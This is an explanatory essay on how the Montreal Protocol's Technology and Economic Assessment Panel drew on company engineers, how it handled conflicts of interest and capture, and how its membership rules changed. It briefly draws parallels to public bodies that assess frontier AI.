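# How the ozone treaty used company engineers on its technical panels, and what AI assessment bodies can learn

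## The ozone treaty, its technical panels and the problem of capture

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its member states, called the parties, decide how quickly to phase out each chemical. A standing body of experts, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), advises them on whether industry can manage without a chemical, and by when. Some of these experts are engineers employed by companies that make or use the chemicals, or that sell replacements for them.

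Company engineers sit on the ozone treaty's technical panels because of what they know. The makers of refrigerators and refrigerants learn in their own test rooms whether a refrigerator will run safely and cheaply on a new fluid, and they gain or lose money depending on the answer. A panel without their staff may misjudge what is possible, but a panel that includes them may drift towards what suits their employers. Public bodies that assess advanced AI face the same difficulty. Employees of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have much of the knowledge of how the newest models work and how they fail, and those companies have a stake in what an assessment concludes.

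### What the treaty controlled

Industrial chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 as a safer replacement for hazardous fluids, such as methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, in home refrigerators. *Synthesis of the Reports* (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999), a summary of ten years of expert assessments for the treaty, traces their spread into air conditioning, foam-blowing, industrial solvents and medical products. More than half of all production went into everyday products, including personal-care sprays, noisemakers and toys. Halons, which contain bromine, put out fires. Farmers treat soil with the pesticide methyl bromide before planting, and traders use it on harvested crops and cargo, as Morrissey (2004) explained in a briefing for the US Congress.

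Sunlight breaks CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up. Bromine destroys ozone in the same way and is many times more effective.

The original treaty covered only CFCs and halons. Each party had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Parties only had to freeze halon consumption, starting in 1992. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. A party multiplied the quantity of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which measures the damage done by a given weight, and added up the results for each group. The limit applied to the group's total, so a country could start with the chemicals that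 were easiest to cut. Developing countries with low consumption could delay all these steps by ten years under Article 5, so they are called "Article 5 parties".

The treaty left half of CFC consumption in place, so it needed a way to be revised. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls in 1990, and at least every four years after that, based on the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts, who have a year to report.

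The reports carry weight because Article 2 lets the parties change the size and timing of the cuts on the basis of the assessments. Under the 1987 text, the parties had to try for consensus first. If that failed, two-thirds of the parties voting could adopt the change, provided they accounted for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Such a decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. A finding that industry can do without a chemical sooner than expected can therefore lead to a legal duty fairly quickly, so companies that buy or sell in the market have a strong interest in the outcome.

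The parties have also added chemicals to the list, including methyl bromide in 1992. Article 6 now even covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many firms adopted in place of CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate.

### From committee to panel to parties

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) set up four panels in October 1988, before the treaty was in force, one each for atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The parties endorsed them at their first meeting, in Helsinki in May 1989. After 1990 the technology and economics panels merged to form TEAP, so there are now three panels.

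TEAP's technical options committees, which each cover a sector, do most of its detailed work. *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, lists the five current committees: foams; fire suppression; methyl bromide; medical uses and chemicals; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. Each committee should have about twenty members, and its co-chairs also sit on TEAP. The committee writes its report by consensus. TEAP reviews the report and sends it to the parties with any comments, but it may change the text only to fix wording or factual errors, and only if the committee's co-chairs agree.

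The parties then decide. The panel's advice does not bind them, but they have often acted on it. Between 1990 and 1992, the panel identified substitutes in every sector that would allow CFC use to end almost completely by 1995–1997. At Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the phase-out dates forward.

The three panels draw on different kinds of people. In the late 1990s the environmental effects panel had 25 scientists, mostly from universities and research institutes. TEAP's committees mixed experts from industry, government and academia, and 230 experts from 46 countries worked on their 1998 assessment. Company staff still co-chair some of these committees. The Ozone Secretariat's *Fire Suppression TOC Members* lists a co-chair of the fire committee from Collins Aerospace, and the Secretariat's 2026 list for the foams committee includes a co-chair from Trane Technologies.

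### Is there harm, and what can replace the chemical?

The panels differ in membership because they answer different questions. The scientific panel asks whether a chemical harms the ozone layer and how badly, while TEAP asks what can replace it, how soon and at what cost. The first terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, divided the work this way in 1989. The scientists were to write chapters on polar ozone, global trends and model predictions. The technical panel was to review how industry made and used the controlled chemicals and to explore every option for phasing them out.

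UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) sets out the first round of conclusions. The scientific conclusions were that man-made CFCs were a major cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, in which about half the ozone disappears each southern spring, and that winter ozone over northern latitudes had fallen by 2 to 6 per cent between 1969 and 1986. Even full compliance with the 1987 cuts would probably not prevent further losses. Only the technical conclusions showed governments what they could ask of industry. Cutting CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000 looked feasible, as did phasing them out completely around 2005. Halon emissions could fall by 50 to 60 per cent by 1997. A total halon phase-out was also feasible, but it would increase the risk of fire damage.

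That last item shows why technical assessment is more exposed to pressure from interested parties. Calling something feasible means judging how much risk, expense or inconvenience is tolerable, and people with different stakes will set the limit in different places. The evidence is also harder to obtain. Rival research groups can check an ozone trend against their own instruments. But if a manufacturer's engineer reports that a substitute ruins compressors after two years, the manufacturer may own the test data, and the only people able to contradict the engineer may work for a competitor.

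### Conflict of interest, bias and capture

TEAP's present rules date from 2012. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* defines a conflict of interest as a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that in a reasonable person's opinion significantly impairs the member's objectivity or creates an unfair advantage for some person or organisation, or appears to do either. The wording is close to the US National Academy of Sciences' definition, which TERA's *Panel Selection & Conflict of Interest* quotes as the standard for TERA's own scientific review panels.

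Mary Koban, a member of the refrigeration committee, develops refrigerants for the Chemours Company. Her *Disclosure of interest* of January 2026 lists the job and a proprietary interest in technology that the committee may consider. Whether such interests create a conflict depends on the committee's task. If a committee had to compare one company's refrigerant with a competitor's, a reasonable person might well object to an employee of either company helping to decide, but would not object to the same employee explaining how to handle flammable fluids safely.

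The ozone rules define bias as a strong opinion or a particular perspective, and do not count it as a conflict of interest. Maria Celina Britto Bacellar, who sits on the same committee, mentions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Refrigeration TOC Members* that she gives lectures promoting natural refrigerants, which include ammonia and hydrocarbons. Even a strong belief in their merits would be bias, and would not bar her from taking part. Her job managing industrial refrigeration products at Johnson Controls counts as an interest instead.

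Other expert bodies make the same distinction. The academy's definition requires "something more than individual bias", ordinarily a financial interest that the committee's work could directly affect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was advised to distinguish strong points of view from conflicts of interest, according to a background paper (IPCC, 2018). The distinction is practical because nobody becomes an expert on refrigerants without forming views about them, and a committee can offset one member's views by appointing somebody who disagrees. Financial ties to an employer require other remedies, mainly disclosure and recusal, which means keeping the member out of part of the work.

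Interest and belief are harder to separate over a working life. An engineer who has spent twenty years on one family of refrigerants probably believes in it. After retiring and selling the shares, the engineer no longer has an interest under the rules, which cover only current interests, but will probably still believe in those refrigerants.

Capture is a lasting bias in a public body's work towards the interests of those it assesses or regulates. It is a property of the whole body, so counting the members with conflicts of interest will not reveal it. Suppose a committee has members from producer firms, which make the controlled chemical, and from user firms, which buy it and can switch to something else. Nearly every member has an interest, but the users want a cheap substitute and may challenge misleading claims from the producers. A committee of independent professors might be more biased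 if they all trained on the same technology, even if none of them had an interest to declare.

In ozone politics, accusations of capture have centred on methyl bromide. Gareau (2010), a sociologist at Boston College, argues that industry interests largely dominate the representation of civil society there, especially when scientific uncertainty is high. This argument concerns the politics around the treaty and does not establish that the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, which also reviews requests for exemptions from the phase-out, favoured industry.

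### Three routes of capture

Capture can affect an expert panel through slanted findings, through options that the panel never considers, and through questions that nobody asks it.

A slanted finding makes an option look better or worse than the evidence warrants. In 1997, 22 members of the methyl bromide committee complained to UNEP that their report had been "unilaterally rewritten" without their consent (Pearce 1997, *UNEP accused of falsifying Methyl Bromide Data*, *New Scientist*). They said the new version was far too optimistic about substitutes for the pesticide, a slant that would have worked against its makers and users. Ministers were to vote the next month on eliminating the chemical. The complaint doesn't establish who was right, since members with a stake in methyl bromide could have drafted too pessimistic a report themselves. But outsiders at least learned of the dispute,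 because there were two versions to compare and 22 people willing to object.

When a panel leaves an option out altogether, there may be no earlier draft or protest to reveal the omission. In a 1989 note, UNEP expected that HFCs and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a related family that still does some harm to ozone, would "probably be essential" as substitutes for CFCs until 2000. The fluorochemical industry makes both. Refrigerators using HFC-134a reached the market between 1990 and 1992, and refrigerators using hydrocarbons, flammable gases such as butane, followed some time between 1992 and 1997. This sequence isn't evidence that anyone on the panel kept hydrocarbons off the list. By 1990 the panel had looked well beyond fluorochemicals in other sectors, reporting that spray cans could work with propellants free of chlorine, fluorine and bromine. Still, the refrigerator case illustrates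 the risk that experts in one family of fluids will describe it with complete accuracy but leave governments with too short a list. This is presumably why the present rules call for expertise "in the different alternatives".

TEAP carries out the assessments that Article 6 requires and any other work the parties request. It does not evaluate policy or judge national plans. A company that doesn't want a question answered can therefore lobby the governments that might ask it, without trying to influence the panel.

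An early gap in the panel's coverage shows how much the list of questions matters, even with no sign that anyone manipulated it. The outline for the 1989 technical report had chapters on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and sterilants, and halons, but none on methyl bromide, although some scientists had worried about its effect on ozone since the mid-1980s. The scientific assessments did not identify it as a significant destroyer of ozone until between 1990 and 1992, and the methyl bromide committee followed in 1993. The panel can raise a neglected subject itself if its members want to, because its annual progress report may include any other matter that TEAP wishes to bring to the parties' attention.

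## What engineers from companies contributed to the phase-out

The first technology panel had about nine months, from October 1988 to July 1989, to work out how industry could manage without CFCs. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which combines the findings of all four panels, is dated 25 July 1989. Companies were already testing replacements, but results on a new solvent or refrigerant might take years to reach the scientific journals. Mostafa Tolba, who then ran UNEP, let the panel recruit engineers from industry, so it could use unpublished results.

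That account comes from UNEP's *Report of the Task Force on Continuing TEAP Legacy* (2007), the panel's history of itself, written for the treaty's twentieth anniversary. Stephen Andersen, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) who had co-chaired the technology panel since 1989, also co-chaired the task force. The report is useful for learning who took part and who paid, but less reliable as a judgment of the panel's work. It lists as a success that no scholar had found significant fault with any of the panel's findings, although 22 members of the methyl bromide committee had disputed their own report in 1997.

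### Who sat on the first committees

Five committees with a total of 110 experts from 22 countries prepared the technology report in 1989. Only one of the five chairs, Lambert Kuijpers of the refrigeration committee, appears to have had a company job at the time. He had spoken at a UNEP workshop the previous October as a researcher at Philips, the Dutch electronics firm. Andersen chaired the solvents committee. Jean Lupinacci, a US official, chaired the foams committee, and Ingrid Kökeritz, who helped to lead Sweden's delegation to the treaty meetings, chaired the aerosols committee. Gary Taylor, a Canadian consultant to both industry and governments, chaired the halon committee.

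The second assessment, two years later, was more than twice as large. UNEP's *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991) counts 240 experts from 38 countries on the technology and economics side. Most committees now had a co-chair from a developing country. The aerosols committee, for example, had José Pons Pons of the Venezuelan firm Spray Quimica. Major Thomas Morehouse of the US Air Force joined Taylor on halons.

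Neither synthesis sorts the experts by employer, but UNEP's 2007 history gives the shares for 1989 to 2006: 47 per cent of contributors came from industry, 23 per cent from government, 9 per cent from universities and 6 per cent from non-governmental organisations. The history's list of past and present members includes people from user firms such as Northern Telecom, Boeing, IBM, Ericsson and Mitsubishi Electric, which cleaned electronics with CFCs; Whirlpool and Carrier, which filled refrigerators and air conditioners with them; and the fire-protection firms Kidde Graviner and Wormald.

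Producer firms, such as DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain, were in a different position because a phase-out would end one of their product lines. In 1989 and 1990, employees of CFC producers were not eligible for the panel or any of its committees. They received invitations later, once their companies supported further cuts and had turned to developing and selling alternatives. The list of members therefore includes several DuPont employees, but it gives no dates of service. The parties never repeated the exclusion. When they added methyl chloroform (another solvent) and methyl bromide to the treaty, employees of the companies that made these chemicals could join at once, even though some of those companies opposed the controls.

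Although the producers were barred from membership, the panel still had access to what they knew. Its forecasts depended on when substitute chemicals would come on the market. Only the producers could provide that information, and they did so publicly. UNEP held a workshop on substitutes at The Hague in the same week it set up the panels, and its *Executive Summaries of the Presentations* (1988) includes one by C. A. McCain of DuPont. McCain listed the candidate chemicals, the toxicity tests still to finish and the plants under construction or conversion. A committee could use this information without giving DuPont a say in its conclusions.

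The separation seems to have mattered. At the same workshop N. Ishikawa, an emeritus professor who directed a research centre in Tokyo, argued that materials other than fluorocarbons could not replace most CFCs. The 1989 panel, which had no CFC producers on it, forecast nearly the opposite. It expected HCFCs to take up to 30 per cent of the existing CFC market by 2000 and HFCs another 10 per cent. Changes in products and processes would meet the remaining 60 per cent, and the fluorochemical industry would lose those sales. A committee that included producers might still have reached the same figure, but it would have found it harder to agree.

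In the Future of Life Institute interview *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), Andersen recalled that he and his Canadian co-chair, Victor Buxton, recruited from organisations already committed to protecting the ozone layer rather than seeking a balance of interests. Andersen feared that people with a stake against a new alternative would become "internal critics". The early committees were still full of interested parties, but the organisers had chosen them partly because their interests favoured a phase-out.

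### Cleaning circuit boards without CFC-113

Electronics makers attach components to circuit boards with solder, and use a chemical called flux to make the solder stick. Flux leaves a residue that can corrode the joints or let current leak between them. In the 1980s many manufacturers washed it off with CFC-113, a solvent that does not burn and is fairly safe for workers to breathe. Cleaning with CFC-113 accounted for about 16 per cent of the world's consumption of the controlled CFCs. Most of this cleaning was in electronics, but the solvent was also used on metal parts, precision equipment and clothes. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, used about a million kilograms of CFC-113 a year.

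Many people doubted that anything could replace CFC-113 as a solvent for cleaning circuit boards. Andersen remembers near panic about cost and disruption after governments signed the treaty in September 1987, and a common belief that only another complex synthetic chemical would work. Even the engineers at AT&T, the American telephone company, were sceptical at first. Their caution was reasonable, since a board that fails in a telephone exchange or a missile costs far more than the solvent needed to clean it.

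The first evidence against this belief came from AT&T, a user of CFC-113. At a conference in January 1988, the company announced that a solvent made from terpenes, oily compounds found in citrus peel and pine trees, could clean about half of its electronics at least as well as CFC-113. It thought the change would be technically possible within a year. These details come from Andersen's memory 33 years later, but the workshop at The Hague shows that other firms were taking terpenes seriously by the end of 1988.

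Margaret Kerr of Northern Telecom told that workshop what her company was doing. It had committed itself to halving its CFC use in three years and to ending it as soon as that was technically and operationally possible. This went well beyond the treaty, which then required no cut at all before 1993. Northern Telecom was working on four approaches:

- low-solids fluxes, which leave so little residue that the board may not need cleaning
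- washing with water
- washing with terpenes
- other solvents

Kerr set out the difficulties of each, and described conservation measures that had already saved the company money. She also listed what the company could not do alone. It wanted to do joint research with government agencies, work more closely with suppliers on testing, and learn from European firms that had more experience of containing solvent vapour. The company was already part of a joint project between government and business, known as China Lake, to set reference standards for clean circuit boards. Buyers who had always specified CFC-113 needed such standards to judge whether boards washed in anything else were clean enough to accept.

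Northern Telecom's results could show only that a method worked on its own circuit boards. The solvents committee could compare results from many factories and tell governments whether every use had an alternative. In 1989 it reported that no single substitute would work for all uses of CFC-113, but that there was a large range of options, including water, alcohols, terpenes and soldering that needed no cleaning. All solvent uses of CFC-113 could therefore end by 2000. The phase-out would depend only partly on new HCFCs, so the fluorochemical industry's timetable no longer determined how fast it could happen.

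The committee probably also helped firms to improve and trust "no-clean" soldering, one of the methods it assessed. This was a considerable service, since an electronics maker is more likely to stop cleaning its boards if its competitors' engineers have tried the method too. In the 2021 interview, Andersen credited the method itself to military and communications suppliers who first met on the committee. He said they patented it and then gave it to the public so that any factory could use it for free. But Northern Telecom was already testing low-solids fluxes, the basis of no-clean soldering, in October 1988, before the committee had done any work, which suggests that the committee's role was more modest than he described.

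Firms also shared results outside the treaty. On 10 October 1989, nine companies, including AT&T, Boeing, Ford, Motorola, Northern Telecom and Texas Instruments, announced the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection (ICOLP). *News focus*, a notice of its launch, describes an agreement to work with the EPA and a plan to share information on alternatives to CFC solvents with industry worldwide. A cleaning manual from EPA and ICOLP credits contributors from both Northern Telecom and DuPont, so CFC users and producers worked together on it. The cooperative and the solvents committee shared so many firms and people that nobody can neatly divide the credit between them.

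By 1991 the use of CFCs as cleaning agents had fallen 41 per cent below its 1986 level, and the first companies expected to stop using CFC-113 in all their operations worldwide by January 1992. The solvents committee now thought that developed countries which had already begun to limit the controlled solvents could phase them out between 1992 and 1994. It thought other developed countries, and developing countries with foreign partners, could do so between 1995 and 2000. The panel could not promise replacements for the solvents used to clean certain precision equipment by 1995, or even by 1997.

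The 1991 synthesis openly corrects the 1989 assessment, which had underestimated how early reductions were feasible, largely because industry and consumers moved faster than the panel expected. The error would have suited firms that wanted more time, but careful engineers would also have made it if they counted only the methods they had seen working. Much the same group of people corrected the error within two years, which makes the second explanation more likely.

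Governments changed the treaty between these assessments. UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) records that delegates met in Nairobi from 28 August to 5 September 1989 to combine the four panel reports and draft the changes. The table gives the phase-out dates that the parties then adopted for developed countries in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. It also includes the dates for halons.

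| | CFCs, including CFC-113 | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty, 1987 | 50% cut from July 1998 | Freeze from 1992 |
| Panel's finding, 1989 | 95–98% cut feasible by 2000 | 50–60% cut feasible by 1997 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut in 1995, 85% in 1997, phase-out in 2000 | 50% cut in 1995, phase-out in 2000 |
| Panel's finding, 1991 | Nearly complete phase-out feasible by 1995–1997 | Nearly complete phase-out feasible by 1995–1997 |
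| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out from January 1996, except essential uses | Phase-out from January 1994, except essential uses |

### Halons and the people who wrote the fire codes

Halons were a harder case, because in 1989 no other chemical had equivalent properties. A halon system can put out a fire in a computer room or an aircraft without ruining the equipment or suffocating the people inside. The halon committee made progress by examining where the gas went. Much of it was released when there was no fire to put out, by installers testing new systems, instructors running training, and faulty systems discharging by accident.

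Fire engineers knew this, and some of them could stop it. UNEP's 2007 history notes that Taylor, while chairing the halon committee, also chaired international fire-protection bodies with the authority to halt testing and training with halons and to approve alternatives. Andersen writes that when the committee found a use that didn't need halon, its chair went back to the standards body and withdrew approval for that use. Coast guard officers on the committee did the same for ships, and international maritime rules went from requiring halon to prohibiting it.

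World production of the two main halons peaked in 1988. By 1991 the fire-protection industry had virtually stopped releasing halon to test systems, and use was falling rapidly. The committee then turned to the "bank", the halon already in cylinders around the world. It estimated that the bank of halon 1301, the type used in fixed systems, might maintain existing equipment for up to 45 years after production ended and supply the most essential new systems for up to 30 years. Governments could therefore ask whether anyone needed newly made halon, instead of whether anyone still needed halon at all.

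The estimates were still tentative because nobody had yet shown that users could manage such a bank. The committee had not explicitly considered a phase-out before 1997, but it had calculated how large the bank would be if production stopped in 1995, 1997 or 2000. The parties chose 1994, going further than the engineers' written advice of 1991. This is some evidence that the committee's caution did not restrain them.

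Taylor judged whether fire protection could do without halon and also helped decide whether to stop using it. This double role would worry anyone who thinks an assessor should have no stake in the result. In this case it sped up the phase-out, because he could hardly keep approving a use after signing a finding that it was unnecessary. But a chair who wanted to protect halon could have used the same two positions to block change.

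### Why employers paid for the time

Employers or sponsors pay for panel members' time, and the treaty's trust fund pays only for the travel of experts from developing countries and countries moving to a market economy. By 2007 the panel's reports took more than 4,000 working days in a typical year. The panel valued this contribution at 2.6 million US dollars, counting 500 dollars for each day and 3,000 dollars a year for each member's travel and expenses. A company that lent a senior engineer for several weeks presumably expected something in return.

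A company with an engineer on the committee benefited partly by learning months ahead what the committee was likely to find feasible. This mattered because the parties could turn a finding of feasibility into a binding deadline. The engineer also learned which methods had failed elsewhere. For a manufacturer about to spend millions on new cleaning lines, this knowledge could easily repay the engineer's salary.

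Companies also liked being able to share the cost of tests. This was easier than it might sound for user firms such as AT&T and Northern Telecom, which competed over telephone equipment but not over how they washed circuit boards. Each could give away a cleaning method without losing a sale. Many engineers had never had permission to work with their counterparts at rival companies, and Andersen says most of them would call this collaboration the best part of their lives.

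Members also gained influence. UNEP's 2007 history says that industry experts helped shape the regulatory incentives that made investment in new technology worthwhile, and that they were soon in high demand as advisers to governments and speakers at conferences. Suppliers paid more attention when a whole industry was asking for the same new product, and some members found new business in ozone protection.

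In the foam industry, this goodwill came with a condition. At The Hague in 1988, H. Creyf, who chaired the technical committee of the European flexible foam makers' association, explained that its members could use less CFC by making denser foam. They would agree to this only if governments promised to ban imports from countries that had not done the same. Their concern was fair, because a foam maker that raised its costs alone would lose customers to one that had not. A treaty with deadlines for everyone removed much of that risk, and it gave firms that had already decided to change a reason to want strict deadlines for the rest.

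Customers also pushed companies to stop using CFCs. According to Andersen, a schoolteacher in Massachusetts and her pupils wrote to McDonald's to ask why it was destroying the ozone layer. The company surveyed its customers, found that they cared, and announced that it would stop buying foam packaging made with CFCs. The trade association for food packaging told the 1988 workshop that political pressure and the growing evidence had made it unacceptable to continue as before. Its members used only about 3 per cent of the CFCs in the United States, and they could switch to HCFC-22 or hydrocarbons.

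### Four explanations of the speed

World CFC production fell by about 40 per cent between 1986 and 1991, well ahead of the first cut that the treaty required. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, an environmental policy scholar, attributes this to feedback between regulation and industry. In his account, each revision of the controls gave firms a reason to look for ways to use less of the chemicals, and what they found made the next revision possible. The technology assessments strengthened this feedback by collecting what firms had learned and presenting it to governments.

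The order of events fits Parson's explanation well. The panel reported in 1989, the parties set end dates in 1990, the panel found in 1991 that industry had overtaken its forecasts, and the parties tightened the dates in 1992. Tolba, too, doubted that governments would have reached either the London or the Copenhagen agreement without the scientific and technical assessments, though he was hardly neutral, having set up the panels. But the scientific findings were also getting worse over the same years. In 1991 the scientific panel reported, for the first time, significant ozone losses in spring and summer over the middle latitudes, where much of the world's population lives. Governments would have wanted faster cuts in 1992 whatever the engineers told them, but the engineers' report could affect how much faster they dared to go.

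Andersen, the only one of these authors who took part, puts more weight on people. In his account, the committees worked because talented engineers, whose own companies needed a solution, faced short deadlines and kept hearing from the scientists that they had not yet done enough. He knows the meetings first-hand and could describe the recruitment policy more frankly than anyone else. He also has an obvious interest in concluding that the panel he built made the difference.

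In *Ozone Connections* (2002), the sociologists Penelope Canan and Nancy Reichman mapped the relationships among panel members as of 1994 and found a close-knit network whose members called themselves the "Ozone Clan". Trust let people from different firms and countries share their failures as well as their successes, so useful methods spread quickly. Deadlines alone do not explain why competitors were willing to be this open. But a group whose members trust each other this much may also stop listening to outsiders, and a map of their relationships cannot show whether that happened.

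Canan and Reichman came to work closely with the people they studied. Canan served on the 2007 task force that wrote the panel's history, and disclosed that she occasionally worked as a consultant for UNEP. Reichman contributed a tribute to the panel's leaders. Brian Gareau, the panel's best-known academic critic, later co-wrote *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2015) with Canan, Andersen and Reichman. These ties don't make their findings wrong, but the literature on the panel has fewer independent sources than its length suggests.

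In the 2010 article on industry and civil society in ozone politics, Gareau argues that the CFC phase-out succeeded because it offered economic opportunities, and that it was about the best outcome CFC producers could have hoped for. If he is right, the committees did not need to persuade companies of anything, because firms cooperated once replacing CFCs suited them.

The dates largely support him on the producers. DuPont restarted its research on alternatives in 1986, the year before the treaty. In March 1988, after a scientific review of the falling ozone levels, it decided to leave the CFC business. By September it had announced that it would convert one plant to make HCFCs and had committed funds to another facility for substitutes. Producers joined the panel only after they had already turned to substitutes, so their engineers on the panel never had to choose between the evidence and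 their employer's main product.

The pattern of early reductions also supports him. Between 1986 and 1991 the use of CFCs fell by 58 per cent in spray cans, where hydrocarbon propellants were much cheaper, but by only 7 per cent in refrigeration. The intended replacement in refrigeration, HFC-134a, had just reached car air conditioners and would not reach household refrigerators until 1992. Panel members from refrigeration companies were presumably as capable and as motivated as those from electronics firms, and their committees were run in the same way, but they had no replacement they could buy. Old equipment slowed the phase-out further, since a refrigerator sold in 1985 might need servicing with CFCs for another fifteen years.

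His explanation works less well for CFC-113 and halons. In 1988, a year after governments signed the treaty, Northern Telecom promised to eliminate CFC-113, although every alternative still had unsolved problems. It did save money on solvent, but it could not have been sure then that the whole programme would save money. CFC-113 producers lost most of the solvent market to water, terpenes and no-clean soldering, which was not the best outcome they could have hoped for. Halon users stopped most of the releases they made for testing and training, even though they had no equivalent replacement.

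In 1992 the parties chose a 1996 phase-out despite the panel's warnings about cost. The panel had said that ending CFC use in refrigeration and air conditioning in 1997 instead of 2000 could cost several billion dollars more, and that moving faster still would raise the cost disproportionately. Up to half of the extra cost might come from refitting car air conditioners in the United States and Japan. Gareau could fairly reply that motorists and equipment owners would pay, while the producers sold them the new refrigerants. But that does not show that the phase-out was painless for the firms whose engineers made up most of the early committees.

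Andersen and Gareau draw different conclusions, but their accounts overlap. Andersen says he recruited from organisations already committed to a phase-out, and Gareau says companies cooperated when a phase-out was in their interest. If both are right, the CFC years show how much company engineers can contribute when their employers want the problem solved, or at least accept that they must solve it, but provide little evidence of how the same engineers would behave if an honest finding threatened a product their employer still meant to sell. Panel members were in that position with methyl bromide, for which Gareau found no comparable economic incentive in the United States.

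## Rules on who may sit and what the panel may say

In 1996, the parties adopted detailed terms of reference for TEAP and its committees. The Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004), a background note for delegates, reprints them. In 2012, the parties replaced the 1996 terms with those in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, which still apply.

Neither version limits how many seats company employees may hold. The 2012 terms come closest. Under them, members are expected to have different perspectives and affiliations, balanced "so far as possible". Otherwise the rules affect company influence indirectly, by setting who chooses the members, how long they stay, what they may write about and who sees their drafts.

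| | 1996 terms | 2012 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations to TEAP | TEAP considers parties' candidates and can propose its own | Only a party can nominate |
| Length of service | No fixed term | Up to four years, renewable |
| Size of a committee | 20–35 members | About 20 members |
| Senior experts on TEAP | 4–6 | 2–4 |
| Balance | About half from Article 5 parties; a mix of regions and expertise | Adds gender and "expertise in the different alternatives" |
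| Government delegates | No rule | No current representative of a party may be a member |
| TEAP co-chairs | No rule against also leading a committee | Should not also lead a committee |
| Advice | Technical information | Adds recommendations "when specifically requested" |

### How an engineer gets a seat

Governments control entry to TEAP itself. A party nominates a candidate through its national focal point, the office that handles the treaty, and the parties decide on the appointment at their annual meeting. Under the 1996 terms, TEAP screened nominations and could propose its own candidates after consulting their governments. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/10* limited this in 2011 by requiring the focal point to agree to every nomination.

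A company therefore cannot place an engineer on TEAP by private arrangement with the co-chairs, and a close-knit group of experts cannot choose its own successors. But companies lobby governments, and a country with a large fluorochemical industry may well nominate somebody from it. Other parties have little reason to object if they want support for their own candidates.

In 2019 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/8* made candidates for TEAP easier to check. Governments must nominate candidates on a standard form, and the Secretariat posts the completed forms for the parties to read before they decide on the nominations. The form asks for employment history, publications and references, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2024). By August 2026 the Secretariat had posted Denmark's nomination of Asbjørn Leth Vonsild as co-chair of the refrigeration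 committee, for a decision that November.

A committee's two co-chairs appoint its ordinary members in consultation with TEAP and do not need the parties' approval. The annual meeting therefore never considers the appointments of the roughly one hundred people who do most of the detailed work. The co-chairs can suggest candidates to governments and turn down candidates that governments propose. According to TEAP, they sometimes decline or defer a nomination to avoid duplicating expertise, and technical expertise can outweigh regional or gender balance. A government cannot fill a committee with staff from its own industry unless the co-chairs let it. But if both co-chairs favour the same technology, consultation with TEAP is the main check on their choices. The 2019 decision does not require anyone to post the forms for ordinary members.

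A published list of gaps, the "matrix of needed expertise", gives outsiders some influence over who sits on the panel. The 1996 terms asked for one. The 2012 terms ask for more detail, including each member's name and affiliation and any missing knowledge of particular alternatives, and require an update at least once a year. If a government sees that nobody on the refrigeration committee has experience with hydrocarbons, it can offer an expert. This rule most directly addresses options that a panel leaves out. But the co-chairs prepare the matrix, and they may not notice a gap in their own knowledge.

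The parties can also identify gaps in the panel's expertise themselves. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added a gradual reduction in HFCs to the treaty, and two years later the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/15* ordered a review of the panel's membership and expertise. It named energy efficiency, climate benefits and safety as fields the panel would need. Safety matters because many HFC replacements are flammable.

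The target of drawing half the members from Article 5 parties protects against a narrower kind of omission. Experts who know only the factories and repair shops of rich countries may overlook what a workshop elsewhere can afford. The panel has moved closer to the target but has not reached it. Article 5 countries supplied 12 of the 39 members of the methyl bromide committee in June 2004 and 9 of TEAP's 21 members in 2024. Members from different countries can still share an interest, since an engineer in São Paulo and another in Chicago may work for the same refrigerant manufacturer.

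The bar on current representatives keeps people who negotiate for a government from writing the evidence they will negotiate over, but it does not exclude all government employees. In 2004, before the bar existed, 21 of the 39 members of the methyl bromide committee worked for government bodies, mostly research institutes but also regulators such as the US EPA. Under the 2012 terms, members should still disclose any work on a government's policy positions for treaty meetings, so people who do such work can presumably be members.

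### Four-year terms that the parties keep renewing

By 2004, 11 of the methyl bromide committee's 39 members had served for more than ten years, nearly as long as the committee had existed, and another ten had served for between five and ten. The 1996 terms did not require anyone to reconsider a committee member's place after a set time.

The 2011 decision introduced four-year terms and applied them to existing members. Those who did not already have a four-year appointment would lose their seats at the end of 2013 on TEAP, or 2014 on the committees, unless they were reappointed. The parties also agreed to confirm every four years which committees they still needed. Fixed terms improve on open-ended appointments because a member who has become too close to one technology can leave at the end of a term without anyone having to prove misconduct.

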